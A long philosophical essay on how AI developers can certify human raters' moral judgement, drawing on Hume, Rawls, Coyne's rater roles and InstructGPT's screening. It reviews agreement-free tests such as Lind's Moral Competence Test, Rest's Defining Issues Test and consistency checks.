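Windsor's own solution relies on the test of time. If a work has pleased people in many countries and ages, we can tell that it is good without appealing to critics. General rules drawn from such works can then be used to identify who has delicacy. For example, two visitors to the National Gallery disagree about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, and one points out that a disciple's receding hand is too large. If the other accepts the rule about proportion but had not noticed the hand, the visitor who spotted it has shown greater delicacy. Caravaggio is an awkward example, though, because his reputation sank in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth,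 largely thanks to a critic. Windsor answers that lasting approval is what counts, even if a critic prompts it.

Another problem is explaining why these five qualities, and not others, make someone a good judge. Hume says that everyone agrees they do. Windsor finds this hard to believe, and cites Víctor Durà-Vilà's argument that a true judge sometimes also needs the courage to champion works against a prevailing prejudice. An agreement test would penalise a rater for showing that courage. Windsor suggests that there may be several "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own good critics. This view is attractive for dance music and cubism. In ethics, it would mean that a company could count as its own world, with its answer key correct by definition, and few people would accept that a company can't be wrong about cruelty.

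### Whether morals have anything like the key in the cask

The test of time might serve as a moral counterpart to the key in Hume's wine cask, but long and widespread approval has been an unreliable guide in ethics. People in many countries and ages accepted slavery. A defender of the test could answer that the enslaved did not accept it, so the approval was never general. This is a good answer, but it assumes the moral claim that everyone's approval counts, and the test was supposed to work without such claims.

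A more promising test would check the facts behind a rater's moral verdict. Rawls rejects the Inquisition's argument that its treatment of heretics was justified because their teaching sent more people to hell. One of his principles forbids setting aside one person's claim for another's without evidence acceptable to inductive reasoning, and no such evidence supports the belief about hell. Similarly, if a rater calls a reply harmless because the dose it recommends is safe, a pharmacologist can check the dose. If another rater thinks a reply would humiliate people who stammer, the developer can ask some of them.

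Evidence of this kind can show that a rater perceived something real, as the thong showed that there was leather in the wine, but it can't show how much that thing matters. Windsor notices a related gap in Hume's story, which never links the taste of leather to a judgement about the wine's quality. The drinkers presumably all agreed that wine shouldn't taste of leather, so the story didn't need to establish that it was a defect. Raters often disagree about how much something matters. Two raters may both know that a joke will hurt some readers, but one may think that its value as satire outweighs the hurt, and surveying the people it hurt won't settle that disagreement.

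So facts can help to certify delicacy, but they are much less useful for certifying that someone gives each interest its proper weight.

### The credentials problem

Philosophers of moral expertise call a closely related difficulty the credentials problem. Someone who needs a moral expert's advice can't tell whether that advice is correct. The problem is less serious in other fields because they have independent checks. A person who knows no meteorology, for example, can still compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather.

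A developer may be able to judge any single output well, given enough time, and need raters only because it has too many outputs to judge itself. In that case, it can check a sample of the raters' work. The problem of certifying raters becomes serious when the developer doubts its own judgement on a subject, as it probably should when many thoughtful people disagree with it.

Philosophers known as conciliationists hold that if two people disagree, and neither has a reason apart from the disagreement itself to think the other more likely to be mistaken, then neither knows the answer. An agreement test breaks this rule on any seriously disputed item, because it treats the disagreement as proof that the candidate is mistaken. To follow the rule, a developer would need other evidence against the candidate, such as haste or ignorance of the facts. Not all philosophers accept this view, and few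 who do would apply it to a candidate who saw nothing wrong with urging a teenager to commit suicide.

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, argues that if moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone believes, as realists think, it is odd that people who happily defer to experts on other subjects are suspicious of deferring to them on moral ones. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion by comparing moral deference to deferring to an equal. It would be strange to drop one's own opinion because someone no better placed to judge disagrees. On this explanation, a developer shouldn't simply adopt a rater's verdict, but ignoring an equal who disagrees would be just as strange.

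One possible independent check on someone's moral advice is to see what happens to the people who act on it. If their lives and relationships improve, this is some evidence that the advice was good. A developer could ask users some months later how things had turned out. However, somebody has to decide which changes are improvements. Bad advice may also suit the person who takes it. A landlord who follows advice to frighten a tenant into leaving may be pleased with the result, so the developer would have to ask the tenant too.

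A better reply looks at how people reach their answers rather than at the answers themselves. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, describes someone deciding whether to accept a morally doubtful job. Such a person will usually prepare before making up their mind by gathering facts, considering similar cases, asking whether self-interest is biasing them, and talking to people they respect. Afterwards they reasonably think they are more likely to be right than when they started, and they could have expected this before knowing which answer they would reach. If preparation can make a person a better judge than they were before, it can also make one person a better judge than another.

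Lohmar's argument is persuasive about single questions, and it gives developers a reason to value preparation that doesn't depend on agreement. It is less persuasive about moral philosophers in general, who are supposed to be better judges because they have more time, training and criticism from colleagues. Philosophers did no better than other academics in experiments on order effects, which counts against such a general advantage. Lohmar recognises that philosophers may be biased too, but expects discussion among them to correct much of this. A person could also be better than average and still be wrong more often than right, if most people judged some kind of case worse than chance. Lohmar therefore thinks that an expert must also be reliable in absolute terms, and argues that most people do at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions. This assumption is plausible, but confirming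 it would require some correct answers to compare with people's verdicts.

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that nobody can be a moral expert, or advise others as one, without knowing moral theory. The selection for D2VBench fits this view because it includes a closed-book theory test. A candidate can show knowledge of several theories without endorsing any, so such a test need not assume that one of them is true. But theories conflict about particular cases, so if an examiner marks a candidate's application of theory as right or wrong, the examiner's own moral views affect the score.

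### Extension, evidence and authority

How much this matters depends on what the raters are for. The circularity argument assumes that the developer is using raters to find something out, a role Coyne calls evidence and distinguishes from extension and authority. Raters who serve as evidence give the developer reasons to believe something, such as that an output is harmful. Raters who serve as authorities give it reasons to act because of who they are, even if they can't show that their verdict is correct. Each role requires a different process from start to finish. Coyne also divides the evidence role in two, because learning about facts and learning about a community's opinions require different raters.

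| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which output best fits company policy? | Designers' labels, or agreement among raters | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or judgement | Is this harmful, given what you know? | Agreement among raters | One verdict is usually enough |
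| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of these checks | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Coyne argues that most combinations of roles fail. Extension can't be combined with authority, because raters have authority only if they represent the public independently of the designers. Choosing raters who agree with the designers, coaching them with examples and overruling them when they disagree all remove that independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since a rater can't follow both the designers' opinion and the truth when they differ. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne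 borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because their members are chosen at random.

Extension and evidence conflict except when the designers themselves want to follow some independent standard. A homeowner who asks for a roof built exactly to her sketch wants, above all, to keep out the rain, so a builder who sees that the design would leak serves her better by saying so than by copying it. Likewise, a developer that wants to avoid real harm should treat raters' disagreement as a possible warning about its own views. But the developer may never get a result as clear as a leaking roof, so adopting this aim doesn't by itself tell it which raters to hire.

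Coyne recommends that developers give raters different roles for different questions. Raters should supply evidence about facts when the question is whether a medical dose is correct, and evidence about the community's views when it is whether repeating a word from a popular song is offensive. Coyne would let the public decide whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy, and let the company decide whether the model's tone should be excited or neutral. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question, Coyne thinks the extension or authority role may be appropriate but the evidence role is not. The circularity argument doesn't apply to these questions, because the developer isn't trying to discover an answer that already exists.

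Many moral questions about outputs are hard to assign to a role. One philosopher may see whether a joke demeans disabled people as a question of fact, while another sees it as a question of community standards. Coyne admits that the choice of role is partly a metaethical question, about what sort of thing moral claims are. A developer that scores raters against its own answers to such questions has in effect chosen extension, perhaps without noticing it.

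### What OpenAI was trying to do

OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and so indirectly to OpenAI's. They didn't say that their raters would discover what is right. An agreement score is the right measure for aligning a model to the researchers' preferences, so using agreement tests for that purpose isn't circular.

Extension also has a moral advantage because, as Coyne observes, it leaves responsibility for the model's behaviour with the developer. The other roles give the developer some grounds for saying that it deferred to somebody else. A company that chooses raters for agreement and then describes them as independent judges appears to share responsibility that it has in fact kept, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". OpenAI's 2022 account of InstructGPT was candid enough that this charge is hard to bring against it.

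According to the paper, InstructGPT reflected not only the researchers' preferences but also those of the raters, who disagreed on many examples, and of the customers whose prompts OpenAI used. Customers don't always want what is good for the people who use their products. They also didn't represent everyone affected by language models, since OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues said they were not claiming that researchers, raters or customers were the right source of preferences, only that their technique could align a model with a particular group for a particular purpose. They doubted that any model could satisfy everyone at once.

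This modest claim fits poorly with the paper's other stated aim of finding raters sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. A rater chosen to extend the researchers' views should set those preferences aside wherever the researchers would. Coyne considers this a minor case of "self-defeat", in which parts of a process work against one another. Coyne also counts both the test of flagging sensitive speech and the candidates' self-assessments as signs of the evidence role. The self-assessments suggest that OpenAI wanted knowledge its own staff lacked. The flagging test is less clear, because the researchers scored it against their own labels, which is a sign of extension by Coyne's own criterion.

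The two aims would be compatible if the researchers preferred a model that avoids upsetting people in many different groups. But then the answer key should have come from those groups. Suppose the researchers and the members of a religious minority would give the same answer on 70 of 100 yes/no items about that minority. A candidate who knew exactly what the minority found offensive would match the researchers 70% of the time, below OpenAI's soft cutoff of 75%. Another candidate who matched the researchers on 80 items would pass, and could agree with the minority on anywhere from 50 to 90 of the 100.

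Ouyang and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty. They suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters who belong to it. But to save money, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each judged by only one rater, so it was usually impossible to give one rater's judgment more weight than another's.

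## Tests of moral judgement that do not score agreement with the tester

A screening test could follow Rawls's rule against defining competence by verdicts by scoring how well a candidate's answers fit together rather than how often they match an answer key. Psychologists have had a test of this kind since the 1970s. In 2025 and 2026, researchers who study moral judgement in language models devised several more, most of which would also work on people. No developer whose rater tests are public has reported using any of these tests to choose raters. The closest methods that rating projects have used are repeated items and the written reasons that Meta and PLLuM collected.

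### Lind's Moral Competence Test

Lind (2021), in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, defines moral competence as the ability to resolve conflicts on the basis of moral principles through thinking and discussion, instead of through violence, deceit or submission to others. Someone with this ability should recognise a good argument for the other side, which is the part that Lind's Moral Competence Test measures:

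1. The person reads a story in which somebody makes a difficult decision. In one of the test's two stories, a doctor performs euthanasia.
2. The person says whether the decision was right or wrong.
3. The person rates six arguments for the decision and six against it, from −4 (strongly reject) to +4 (strongly accept).
4. After both stories, the scorer calculates how far the 24 ratings depend on the moral quality of the arguments.

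Lind took his measure of quality from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who distinguished six types of moral reasoning, from obedience to authority (type 1) and self-interest (type 2) up to universal principles (type 6). Each story has one argument of each type on each side. In the doctor's story, the type 6 argument in favour is that he had to follow his conscience, and the type 6 argument against is that protecting life is everyone's highest moral obligation. A person who responds to quality should rate these two about equally, whatever they think of euthanasia.

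The score, C, is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that follows the type of argument:

C = 100 × SS_type / SS_total

SS_total is the sum of the squared differences between each rating and the person's average rating. SS_type is the same sum with each rating replaced by the person's average for arguments of the same type.

The table shows how two people, G and H, might rate the arguments in one story.

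| Type of argument | G, own side | G, other side | H, own side | H, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | +2 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| 4 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| 5 | +3 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| 6 | +3 | −1 | +4 | +1 |

Both people's ratings average 0. G's ratings have an SS_total of 56 and an SS_type of 8, so G scores 14. H's ratings have an SS_total of 62 and an SS_type of 35, so H scores 56. G accepts every argument on one side and rejects every argument on the other. H also prefers arguments for H's own side, but accepts the best argument against it and rejects the worst argument for it. According to Lind, average scores rarely exceed 30, so G is more typical than H.

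A single rating would not reveal the difference, as Lind (2017) points out in *From Donders’ Dilemma to Objective Internal Assessment*. G and H both strongly accept the type 6 argument for their own side, but only the whole pattern of their ratings suggests whether they accept it for its quality or its conclusion.

The formula does not score a candidate's view on euthanasia or reward a preference for the higher types. If H's ratings ran in the opposite order, with obedience at the top and universal principles at the bottom, H would still score 56. But using the formula means accepting Kohlberg's types as the right way to sort arguments, and Lind relied on experts in Kohlberg's theory to confirm that each argument represented its type. A candidate who sorted the arguments by another sensible standard, such as factual accuracy, could score close to 0. So could someone who thought that conscience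 should count for much more in one story than in the other, because the formula counts this difference as a lack of competence.

### Disputes about Lind's score

Lind defends the test with predictions from Kohlberg's theory. People should prefer the six types in Kohlberg's order, and their ratings of neighbouring types should correlate more closely than their ratings of distant ones. People with higher C-scores should also prefer the higher types more clearly. Lind reports that studies have confirmed these predictions with very few exceptions. These results show that the test fits Kohlberg's theory, but they don't show that high scorers judge real cases well.

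The most serious challenge comes from Donald Biggs and Robert Colesante, who tested 772 people in the United States in 2015. Their abstract appears in *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*, an entry in a catalogue of resources for teaching ethics. Their data mostly met Lind's criteria, but once they controlled for which types of argument people preferred, those with higher C-scores were more dogmatic and had less democratic attitudes. This may be because a person who applies a single scheme to every argument will score well, however rigid the scheme.

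The score may also not reflect concern for other people, which matters for Rawls's fourth characteristic. Faiciuc (2023) compared the test with a questionnaire on which people choose among moral reasons. Of the study's measures, a preference for the questionnaire's most principled reasons was most closely related to impartial benevolence.

Lind reports that people who were told to fake a higher C-score could not do so, which is an advantage over most questionnaires. But a candidate who knew the formula could score 100 by sorting the arguments into types and giving all four arguments of a type the same rating. A language model could do the sorting. Lind says nobody should use the test to make high-stakes decisions about individuals, partly because sanctions undermine a test's validity. Commercial use also requires his written permission.

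A developer could still borrow the design. Candidates would decide whether a model should have refused a request, then rate arguments for and against refusing. The developer would have to decide which arguments were good, but people who disagree about a verdict can often agree on which arguments are good. Someone who thinks a model should help a novelist describe a poisoning can see that "a reader might copy it" is a better objection than "the company's lawyers would dislike it".

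### Rest's Defining Issues Test

James Rest's Defining Issues Test, published in the 1970s, also uses dilemmas and Kohlberg's stages, but it favours one kind of reasoning. Respondents read a list of considerations that might bear on each dilemma and rank the most important. The P-score, as Western Sydney University's *What is the P score?* explains, is the share of the available points that a respondent gives to "postconventional" considerations, those at Kohlberg's stages 5 and 6:

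P = 100 × points given to postconventional considerations / total points available

The original version of the DIT has six dilemmas, and the top four considerations in each earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so the total is usually 60. Someone who always ranks postconventional considerations first and second, and others third and fourth, gets 42 points, or 70%. The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* lists insisting on due process and protecting basic rights among the postconventional considerations. It recommends a newer score, N2, which also rewards people for rating appeals to personal interest lower than postconventional considerations.

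The test doesn't require a particular verdict, since a person can reach either verdict by postconventional reasoning. But it scores people on the principles they accept, which breaks the other half of Rawls's rule. A candidate who gives great weight to keeping the law because other people have relied on it will score lower than one who appeals to rights.

The best defence of the scoring is that most people seem to recognise the order of the stages. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements by moral sophistication. Individual answers varied a great deal, but the order that best fitted them matched Kohlberg's. This shows that the order is more than Kohlberg's own opinion, but not that more sophisticated reasons are better, and the students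 may have learned at school which reasons sound sophisticated.

That last possibility also makes the test easy to game. The P-score measures a preference for higher types of reasoning, and Lind cites a 1983 experiment in which participants successfully faked that preference when told to. Language models may do something similar without instruction. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that their postconventional scores drop considerably when researchers change the wording or the language, and interprets the drop as a sign that models match the form of principled reasoning.

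### Changing details that shouldn't matter

A tester can present the same case twice in different forms and check whether the verdict changes, rather than whether it is right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used this approach to show that the order in which philosophers see cases affects their judgements. Recent work on language models has extended it to wording, narrators, distractions and rankings.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in charge of simulated decisions, such as whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. They wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording. In the worst case, the share of runs in which a model took a given action changed by 99 percentage points between wordings. They ran each version of the undecided dilemmas 100 times. This would not work with a person, who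 would remember the earlier answers, so a developer testing raters would need many different cases, each in two versions spaced apart in the test.

Changing the narrator is a more thorough test. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) retold disputes from a different point of view while keeping the conflict the same. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the models' verdicts stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. A rater who sides with whichever party tells the story, landlord or tenant, lacks the freedom from prejudice that Hume and Rawls both require. But the way a narrator tells a story can also be evidence. An apologetic landlord may deserve a milder judgement than a gleeful one, so the tester has to keep such signs of attitude out of both versions.

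Tests that add distractions to a case come closest to testing delicacy. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added irrelevant details, an emotional but unrelated story, or an unrelated conversation, asked again, and measured how similar in meaning the two lists were. The models often named more or fewer features the second time, but the content of the lists remained stable.

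This method fits Hume's definition well, because it tests whether a person still perceives an ingredient when the mixture gets larger. A candidate who notices condescension in a two-sentence reply but misses it in the middle of a long and helpful one is less delicate in Hume's sense, and the candidate's own first answer shows this. However, a candidate who misses the condescension both times will look stable. Kilov and colleagues therefore rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the plain cases. The longer versions need no answer key, but the method still depends on human judgements of the plain cases. It also would not screen out candidates who use AI, since all eight models passed.

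Another test checks whether a rater's rankings are consistent. A rater that finds output X worse than Y, and Y worse than Z, should find X worse than Z. If its answers break this rule, known as transitivity, no scale of wrongness could have produced them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, in modes without extended reasoning, on pairs of wrongs that violated seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness. Only 36 of 60 sets of answers fitted even a loose version of a single ranking. Presenting each pair in the opposite order changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons.

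When Wasson and colleagues combined all of a model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking of principles, but that ranking matched none of the separate sets of answers. A developer who averages a rater's answers over both orders could likewise credit the rater with a ranking it does not have, so the developer has to check for consistency before averaging.

A transitivity test must also be fairly long. Three pairwise choices among three outputs have eight possible outcomes, and only two of them form a cycle. Someone who chooses at random therefore passes a single set of three 75% of the time, but passes all of ten separate sets only about 6% of the time. The test requires few assumptions about morality, though some philosophers deny that "worse than" is always transitive. A rater can also pass it without making any moral judgements, because always calling the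 longer output worse never produces a cycle.

### Changing details that should matter

A candidate who calls everything harmless is consistent, so the tester also has to change facts that should affect the verdict. A 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposes testing language models with both relevant and irrelevant changes. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one co-author's university, gives the example of deceiving a spouse. The verdict should depend on whether the deception is part of planning a surprise party, but not on whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

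The tester has to decide in advance which facts matter, and this is a moral decision. Nearly everyone agrees about Mondays and surprise parties, but people disagree about whether a joke about stammering becomes acceptable when the teller stammers. A test that includes only the differences people agree on leaves out the disputed ones, just as an uncontroversial answer key does.

Libert and colleagues reduce the assumptions by changing only one quantity at a time, such as the price of the upgrade offered to the elderly customer. To pass, a model may change its verdict at most once as the price rises, a requirement they call monotonicity. This suits rater tests because it allows raters any threshold for changing their verdict. Candidate A from the earlier 100-item example, who flagged only the worst of five levels of harm, failed the agreement test but would pass this one every time.

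Candidate B, who passed the agreement test, would struggle with the monotonicity check. B flagged 20% of outputs at levels 1 and 2, 70% at level 3 and 85% at levels 4 and 5. If B judged each output independently at these rates, B would complete a series of five outputs without flagging one and then passing a higher-level one about 59% of the time, and would complete three such series only about 21% of the time. The monotonicity check thus reverses the result of the agreement test and picks out the candidate who is better at telling worse outputs from milder ones. It still depends on the tester being right that each step makes the output worse.

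Somebody who gives the same answer to everything would pass this check as well. To catch such people, Libert and colleagues added versions of each scenario in which everyone affected prefers the same option and the relevant authority permits it. That option is to act in some versions and not to act in others, so anyone who always gives the same answer will get some of them wrong. The researchers describe treating the preferred and permitted option as correct as their only normative commitment. It is mild, although some moral views would reject it, for example where everyone involved agrees to something degrading.

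A tester can also remove a fact that the verdict depends on. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses five abilities in language models, including recognising when information is missing. Rawls counts a judgement as considered only if it follows a careful inquiry into the facts and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side. Rating interfaces usually require raters to choose between the outputs on the screen. A developer could add an "I need to know more" button and include some items for which that is the best answer, such as a request for a neighbour's daily schedule with no reason given. Candidates who discovered this could press the button whenever a case looked difficult, so the test would also need difficult cases with no missing facts.

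### Describing other people's interests

None of these checks covers Rawls's fourth characteristic, sympathetic knowledge of other people's interests. Testers could ask candidates to describe what each party to a dispute stands to lose, and have people in the same positions judge the descriptions.

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar test, the "ideological Turing test", in which people try to pass as holders of a view they reject. In a version for raters, a candidate with no religion would explain why a joke about a pilgrimage might hurt. Twenty pilgrims would each read this explanation beside one by another pilgrim and try to pick out the outsider's. If only about ten succeeded, about as many as would by guessing, the candidate would have shown good imaginative knowledge of the interest at stake.

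The developer would not need to know the right answer, but it would have to choose which interests to include and who can speak for them. Pilgrims, for example, may disagree about what a pilgrimage means. A swindler who understands pilgrims but doesn't care about them would also pass. Candidates would have to take the test under supervision, because they could otherwise use a language model to write convincingly from a pilgrim's point of view.

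### The same verdict for different reasons

Two raters who always agree may do so for different reasons, and the difference will eventually affect their ratings. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people from a pool of five judge each of 500 short moral cases. For some kinds of case, the judges also selected the principles behind their verdicts from a list of ten, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. They agreed with each other on 88.1% of verdicts.

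The principles they chose overlapped much less. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both people chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one person chooses harm and disrespect and another chooses harm and dishonesty, the overlap is one third. The average was 0.420 for everyday wrongs and 0.265 for cases about duties and excuses. These figures are not directly comparable with the 88.1%, because people have more ways to differ when choosing several items from a list of ten than when choosing one of two verdicts. Machidon and colleagues caution that an act can be wrong for several reasons, so two people can choose different principles without either being mistaken.

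One case shows that people and models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A driver who is supposed to pay at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All three people rejected the excuse, and two of them called it irrelevant to the duty to pay. Every language model in the study also rejected it, but on the grounds that it was morally wrong. A rater who reasons this way has noticed the theft but may have missed the question of whether stealing a car releases anyone from paying a toll.

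Rawls's own method would not detect this difference straight away, because a considered judgement, as he defines it in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, states which interest should prevail and gives no reasons. Two judges with different reasons therefore look identical until a case comes up where their principles give different answers.

A tester can check a candidate's stated reason against their verdicts on later cases. Suppose two candidates reject a reply that rudely tells a customer a lie. One says the reply is dishonest, and the other says it is disrespectful. The tester then shows both of them a courteous lie and a rude truth. The first candidate should object more to the lie, and the second more to the rudeness. If either does the opposite and can't explain why, the stated reason probably did not produce the original verdict. This check compares each candidate's verdicts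 only with their own stated reason, so it favours neither honesty nor respect. It is also harder to fake than a written reason alone, since candidates don't know which later case will test what they wrote.

### Letting candidates judge one another

A developer could also leave the selection to the candidates. The best-known experiment along these lines, reported in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), concerned values rather than raters. A language model interviewed 500 Americans about what should guide an AI's answers to three divisive prompts, including one asking for advice about abortion. Participants then considered people who had moved from one value to another and said whether those people had become wiser. Where enough participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They called the resulting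 network a moral graph.

Values that came from relevant experience, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named these women as experts. About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not win. The method resembles Hume's answer to the bad critic, since it relies on what people acknowledge once someone else points it out.

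To select raters this way, a developer could have candidates read one another's reasons anonymously and say which had improved their own view of the case. This still assumes that people can recognise better judgement than their own. Lind mentions a study that casts some doubt on this, in which people who scored higher on his measure of moral competence were also better at estimating other people's.

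Whether voting works depends on the candidates who do not notice the problem themselves. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are perceptive and prefer a perceptive explanation to an ordinary one 80% of the time. If the other 80 can't tell the two apart and choose at random, a vote goes to the perceptive explanation 56% of the time on average, and it will win a majority of 99 independent votes nearly nine times in ten. But if the other 80 are slightly put off by it, perhaps because it sounds oversensitive, and prefer it only 40% of the time, the average falls to 48%. Collecting more votes then makes the perceptive explanation more likely to lose.
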